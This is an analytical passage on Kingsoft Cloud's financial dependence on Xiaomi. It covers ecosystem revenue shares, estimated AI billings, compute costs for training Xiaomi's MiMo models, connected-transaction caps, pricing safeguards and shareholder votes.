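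Some of the fall probably had little to do with Kingsoft Cloud. According to 中金在线, the broker Shenwan Hongyuan said earnings and valuations both fell across Hong Kong technology shares in 2026. Kingsoft Cloud joins the Hang Seng TECH Index on 7 December 2026, when the index expands from 30 companies to 50. Funds that track the index will have to buy the shares, which may support the price for a while but won't change the company's interest costs.

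Brokers remained much more optimistic than the market. All 16 in one November survey recommended buying the shares or holding more of them than the market average. Their targets ranged from 8 to 13.7 Hong Kong dollars and averaged 10. A few months earlier, when the shares were at 6.33, Google's finance page showed an average target of 11.11. The price had since halved, while the average target had fallen by only about a tenth. The two averages cover different groups of brokers, but targets that change so little when the price halves are weak evidence of what the shares are worth.

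## How much of the business depends on Xiaomi and its AI models?

The Xiaomi and Kingsoft groups, which Kingsoft Cloud calls its ecosystem, reportedly brought in 26.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. They probably accounted for slightly less than a third of its AI billings. Xiaomi is by far the larger customer. It uses Kingsoft Cloud for training, inference, storage and ordinary computing, but neither company is known to have said which of Xiaomi's models ran there.

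### Revenue from the ecosystem

| Quarter | Ecosystem revenue (million yuan) | Total revenue (million yuan) | Ecosystem share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | about 376 | about 1,886 | 20% |
| Q3 2025 | 690.8 | 2,478 | 28% |
| Q3 2026 | about 920 | 3,478 | 26.5% |

Kingsoft Cloud published the 2025 figure and said it was up 83.8% on a year earlier, so the 2024 figure is an estimate calculated from that growth rate. The 2026 figure and its growth of 33.3% come from reports. The 2026 figure is more credible because it fits the company's published revenue for both years.

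The ecosystem accounted for more than half of the company's revenue growth in the year to the third quarter of 2025, but less than 25% in the following year. Revenue from other customers rose by about 43% in that second year, faster than revenue from the ecosystem.

Kingsoft Cloud's fees from Xiaomi alone for cloud services rose from 868 million yuan in 2023 to 1.27 billion in 2024 and 2.26 billion in 2025, according to its *Form 6-K* (2026), a circular sent to shareholders in May. These fees made up 16% of Kingsoft Cloud's revenue in 2024 and 23.6% in 2025. The 2025 increase equaled 55% of the company's revenue growth that year.

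Kingsoft Corporation and its subsidiaries buy much less than Xiaomi. Their agreement with Kingsoft Cloud capped their purchases at 330.5 million yuan in 2024. Caixin reports that Kingsoft Corporation builds AI features for its office software and games on Kingsoft Cloud's computing infrastructure, so its purchases may be growing too.

### The ecosystem's share of AI billings

Kingsoft Cloud does not publish AI billings by customer, but growth rates give an estimate. In the third quarter of 2026, AI billings reportedly rose 105% for the ecosystem and 120% for other customers, while the total rose 115%. The total has to be an average of the two groups, weighted by their size a year earlier. If *s* is the ecosystem's share a year earlier, then:

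105*s* + 120(1 − *s*) = 115

This gives *s* = 1/3. The ecosystem grew slightly more slowly than the rest, so its share would since have fallen to about 32%, or roughly 535 million yuan of the 1.68 billion billed.

The result is sensitive to rounding because the three growth rates are so close together. A reported 105% could be anything from 104.5% to 105.5%, and if all three rates are off by up to half a point, the share a year earlier could be anywhere from 27% to 40%. Calculating total growth from the billings themselves gives a more exact figure of 115.1%, which narrows the range to 29–36% a year earlier and 28–34% now.

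These estimates also imply that the ecosystem's spending on everything except AI was flat or falling. Its AI billings would have grown by about 270 million yuan over the year, while total revenue from the ecosystem grew by 230 million. Billings and revenue are not quite the same measure, so the difference may not be real, but AI still seems to account for nearly all of the growth in what Xiaomi and Kingsoft buy.

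### What Xiaomi needs the computing for

Xiaomi released its first large language model, MiLM-6B, in 2023, with about 6.4 billion parameters. A second generation in 2024 ranged from 0.3 billion to 30 billion parameters, with the smaller versions meant to run on devices. Xiaomi began its newer series, MiMo, in April 2025 with MiMo-7B, a small model for mathematics and programming. It released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025 and the much larger MiMo-V2-Pro in March 2026.

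Xiaomi also needs computing for the voice assistant in its phones and home devices, for driver assistance in its cars and for robots. The voice assistant mostly needs inference, and its load grows with its number of users. Driver assistance requires repeated training on large amounts of recorded driving, so it uses a lot of storage as well as GPUs.

Xiaomi spent 33.1 billion yuan on research and development in 2025 and plans to spend about 200 billion between 2026 and 2030. It has said it will invest about 60 billion yuan in AI over three years, including more than 16 billion in AI and robotics in 2026. These sums cover salaries and equipment as well as rented computing, but they are large enough for Xiaomi to buy much more from Kingsoft Cloud or to run a large computing operation of its own.

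### How much computing does a MiMo model take?

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, two to produce the model's prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Active parameters are those the model uses for each token. MiMo-7B uses all of its parameters, but MiMo-V2-Flash uses only about 15 billion of its 309 billion.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
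|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | 7 billion | 25 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 15 billion | 27 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |

An Nvidia H800 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. If Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Flash on H800s at that rate, it would have needed about 71,000 GPU-days, which is about a week on 10,000 GPUs or ten weeks on 1,000. The H20 has about 15% of the H800's processing power and would take six to seven times as long. Training at 8-bit precision could shorten either estimate considerably.

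At an assumed rental price of 15 yuan per GPU-hour, the H800 run would cost about 26 million yuan, or roughly 1% of what Xiaomi paid Kingsoft Cloud in 2025. The estimate leaves out failed runs, experiments and later rounds of training, which can cost more than the main run. Still, training any single model of this size appears to be a small part of Xiaomi's bill. Inference, driver assistance, storage and general research probably account for most of it.

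Xiaomi buys AI computing from Kingsoft Cloud, which says in its May circular that its services help support Xiaomi's "large model training and inference workloads". The circular also mentions the MiMo series, but does not say that Xiaomi trained any MiMo model on Kingsoft Cloud's servers. That is a reasonable inference given the size of the relationship, but Xiaomi could have trained some or all of the models elsewhere.

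### Xiaomi's own GPU cluster

Xiaomi may have an alternative to Kingsoft Cloud in its own GPU cluster. The Chinese outlet Jiemian News first reported in December 2024 that Xiaomi was setting up a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Jiemian said the plan had been under way for several months and that Xiaomi's model team had about 6,500 GPUs when it was formed.

Neither Xiaomi nor Kingsoft Cloud is known to have confirmed who runs the cluster. "Its own" could mean that Xiaomi owns the machines, or that Kingsoft Cloud or another provider runs them for Xiaomi's exclusive use. Xiaomi's payments to Kingsoft Cloud rose 77% in the year after the report, so the cluster didn't replace the computing Xiaomi rents in 2025. Some of those payments may have been for the cluster.

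### The agreements and their caps

Xiaomi holds about 10.29% of Kingsoft Cloud's shares. Under Hong Kong's listing rules, this makes it a connected person, meaning a party close enough to influence a deal in its own favour. Kingsoft Cloud therefore has to set an annual cap on each type of business it does with Xiaomi. The table shows these caps in millions of yuan. Where the company proposed a change in 2026, the original figure comes first.

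| Type of business | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services sold to Xiaomi | 2,309.8 | 3,138.3 → 4,000 | 4,035.1 → 6,000 |
| Hardware bought from Xiaomi | 33.5 (from 29 July) | 6.7 (to 28 July) → 1,000 (full year) | 1,500 |
| Data-centre services bought from Xiaomi | 41 (from 29 July) | 82 → 100 | 82 → 150 |
| Access to Xiaomi's models | – | 20 (from 23 April) | 50 |

A cap of 14.2 billion yuan reported in May 2026 does not match these figures. It is more than twice the highest annual cap for cloud services, and it exceeds the three-year total, which is 12.3 billion yuan even after the increase. It may include other types of business, but it is not an annual limit on Xiaomi's purchases of cloud services from Kingsoft Cloud.

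The caps are also poor forecasts of Xiaomi's spending, which was about 65% of the cap for cloud services in 2023, 79% in 2024 and 97.6% in 2025. Kingsoft Cloud justified the increase in the 2026 cap by pointing to Xiaomi's fees up to 23 April, which were 749 million yuan, 81% more than in the same period of 2025.

Growth seems to have slowed since then. Even if Xiaomi accounted for all of the ecosystem's third-quarter revenue and kept buying at that rate from late April to December, its 2026 total would be about 3.3 billion yuan, slightly above the old cap but well below the new one. Reaching 6 billion in 2027 would require an average of 1.5 billion a quarter, compared with 920 million for the whole ecosystem in the third quarter.

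The caps do not commit Xiaomi to buying anything. Individual contracts may include minimum payments, but Kingsoft Cloud has not published them.

### How the companies set prices

Kingsoft Cloud charges Xiaomi under the same pricing formula as its other public cloud customers. The price depends mainly on how much a customer uses and for how long, though Kingsoft Cloud also considers its costs, expected profit and market prices. Staff check each quarter that Xiaomi is not getting better terms than unrelated customers, and the independent directors and the auditor review the transactions once a year.

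Kingsoft Cloud hired Somerley Capital, a financial adviser, to assess the 2026 changes. Somerley compared three randomly selected Xiaomi contracts with two for similar services to unrelated customers, and found that Xiaomi paid no less than those customers. This offers some reassurance, but five contracts are a small sample for a relationship worth more than 2 billion yuan a year. Somerley also relied on information from the company without independently verifying it.

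The comparison was designed to detect prices that were too low, which would hurt Kingsoft Cloud's other shareholders. It was less suited to detecting prices that were too high, which would make Kingsoft Cloud's growth and margins look better than they would if it sold the same services to unrelated customers. There is no evidence that Xiaomi has overpaid, but the published accounts cannot rule it out because they do not show profit by customer.

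### Who votes on the increase

The higher caps for cloud services and hardware exceeded a 5% threshold in the listing rules, so Kingsoft Cloud put them to a shareholder vote at its annual meeting on 30 June 2026. Data-centre services and access to Xiaomi's models fell below the threshold and needed only disclosure and annual review.

Neither Xiaomi nor the trustee holding unvested staff shares could vote on Xiaomi's deals, which left just under 90% of the shares eligible. Two directors who also hold positions at Xiaomi, Qu Heng and Zhang Duo, abstained when the board considered the changes.

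Kingsoft Corporation, however, was apparently free to vote. Kingsoft Cloud counted only Xiaomi's shares and the trustee's among those that had to abstain, so a shareholder could count as "independent" despite having ties to Xiaomi. Lei Jun has long had a leading role at both Kingsoft Corporation and Xiaomi. Because this large and probably friendly shareholder could vote, the increases were unlikely to fail.

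These caps and votes might no longer be required if Kingsoft Cloud issued enough new shares to others to bring Xiaomi's stake below 10%. Hong Kong generally treats a shareholder as connected at 10% or more, and Xiaomi is only just above that level. Another rule could still link the companies, however, and Kingsoft Cloud said in May that it had no immediate plans to issue shares.

### What Kingsoft Cloud gets from Xiaomi

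Kingsoft Cloud is also becoming a much larger customer of Xiaomi. It bought 29.6 million yuan of hardware from Xiaomi between late July and December 2025, and none in the first months of 2026. In April, it said it expected to buy about 930 million yuan's worth over 2026 (*Form 6-K*, 2026). Its agreement with Xiaomi covers network switches and "other hardware equipment", which could include servers.

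Kingsoft Cloud says it needs the hardware largely to serve Xiaomi. Xiaomi would be selling equipment to Kingsoft Cloud and then paying to use services that run on it. This can make commercial sense if Xiaomi gets better prices from manufacturers, especially during a shortage. But it makes sales to Xiaomi a less clear measure of demand, since some of the money goes back to Xiaomi for equipment.

Kingsoft Cloud has committed to getting at least two outside quotations before each purchase and to buying from Xiaomi only if Xiaomi's offer is better. But when it describes its internal controls, it says only that staff "usually" seek those quotations.

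Kingsoft Cloud also plans to resell access to Xiaomi's MiMo models, so its customers can call them through the same platform as other models. The 2026 cap for this is 20 million yuan, or 0.5% of the cap on Xiaomi's own cloud purchases. Reselling MiMo matters less to Kingsoft Cloud than supplying the computing Xiaomi needs to develop and run it.

Xiaomi has also financed equipment for Kingsoft Cloud. Their earlier agreement allowed up to 1.4 billion yuan of finance leases a year from 2022 to 2024. The current agreement still refers to leased assets and interest rates, which suggests that leasing continues. Kingsoft Cloud also lists loans from related parties among its sources of funds in its 2026 interim results. When the company revised the agreement in 2026, it left the caps for business other than cloud services unchanged.

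### Does Xiaomi make the expansion safer?

Xiaomi's demand makes it less risky for Kingsoft Cloud to buy servers before it has signed contracts for them. The two companies have worked together for more than a decade, and Xiaomi publishes its spending plans, so Kingsoft Cloud can predict its demand better than it could a young AI company's. Xiaomi is also a shareholder and would lose money if Kingsoft Cloud failed. Having such a large, dependable customer probably helps Kingsoft Cloud borrow, too.

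The board argues that the company does not rely too heavily on Xiaomi, because its customers come from many industries and its other revenue is growing. The third-quarter figures support this better than the 2025 figures did. Other customers' AI billings are growing slightly faster than the ecosystem's, and the ecosystem's share of total revenue has fallen a little.

But Kingsoft Cloud's dependence is still large compared with its profit. If the ecosystem cut its AI purchases by a fifth, Kingsoft Cloud would lose about 107 million yuan of billings a quarter, more than twice its third-quarter operating profit. It would save some electricity and network costs, but depreciation and interest would continue. Kingsoft Cloud tends to buy servers outright for customers like Xiaomi, so it could not return them to a leasing company.

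If Xiaomi left, Kingsoft Cloud's ability to rent the servers to someone else would depend on why. If Xiaomi moved its work to its own cluster while computing was still scarce, Kingsoft Cloud could probably fill the servers fairly quickly from its backlog of orders. If Xiaomi cut spending because AI demand was falling generally, other customers would probably be cutting back too, and rental prices would fall.

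Xiaomi could afford to build more of its own computing infrastructure. At 1 to 3 million yuan per eight-GPU server, a 10,000-GPU cluster would cost roughly 1.3 to 3.8 billion yuan before networking, buildings and power. Xiaomi paid Kingsoft Cloud 2.26 billion yuan in 2025. Owning makes the most sense for work that keeps the chips busy all year, such as steady inference or continual training, which is also some of the most valuable business for a cloud company. Renting would still be useful for short peaks in demand.

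A sudden cut looks less likely, though Xiaomi's main businesses are under pressure. Its phone shipments fell in the third quarter of 2026 as memory prices rose, and its car and home-device businesses faced weak demand in China and stronger competition. Its president, Lu Weibing, said that the difficult period for phones might last a while and that Xiaomi was still increasing its investment in technology (ITBear科技资讯, *小米集团 Xiaomi Corporation 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿*, 2026).

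The current agreement on cloud services runs to the end of 2027. If Kingsoft Cloud buys a server for Xiaomi in late 2026 and depreciates it over five years, nearly four years of depreciation will remain when the agreement ends. The companies can renew it if both agree, as they have before, but Xiaomi can then compare the price with the cost of running its own machines.
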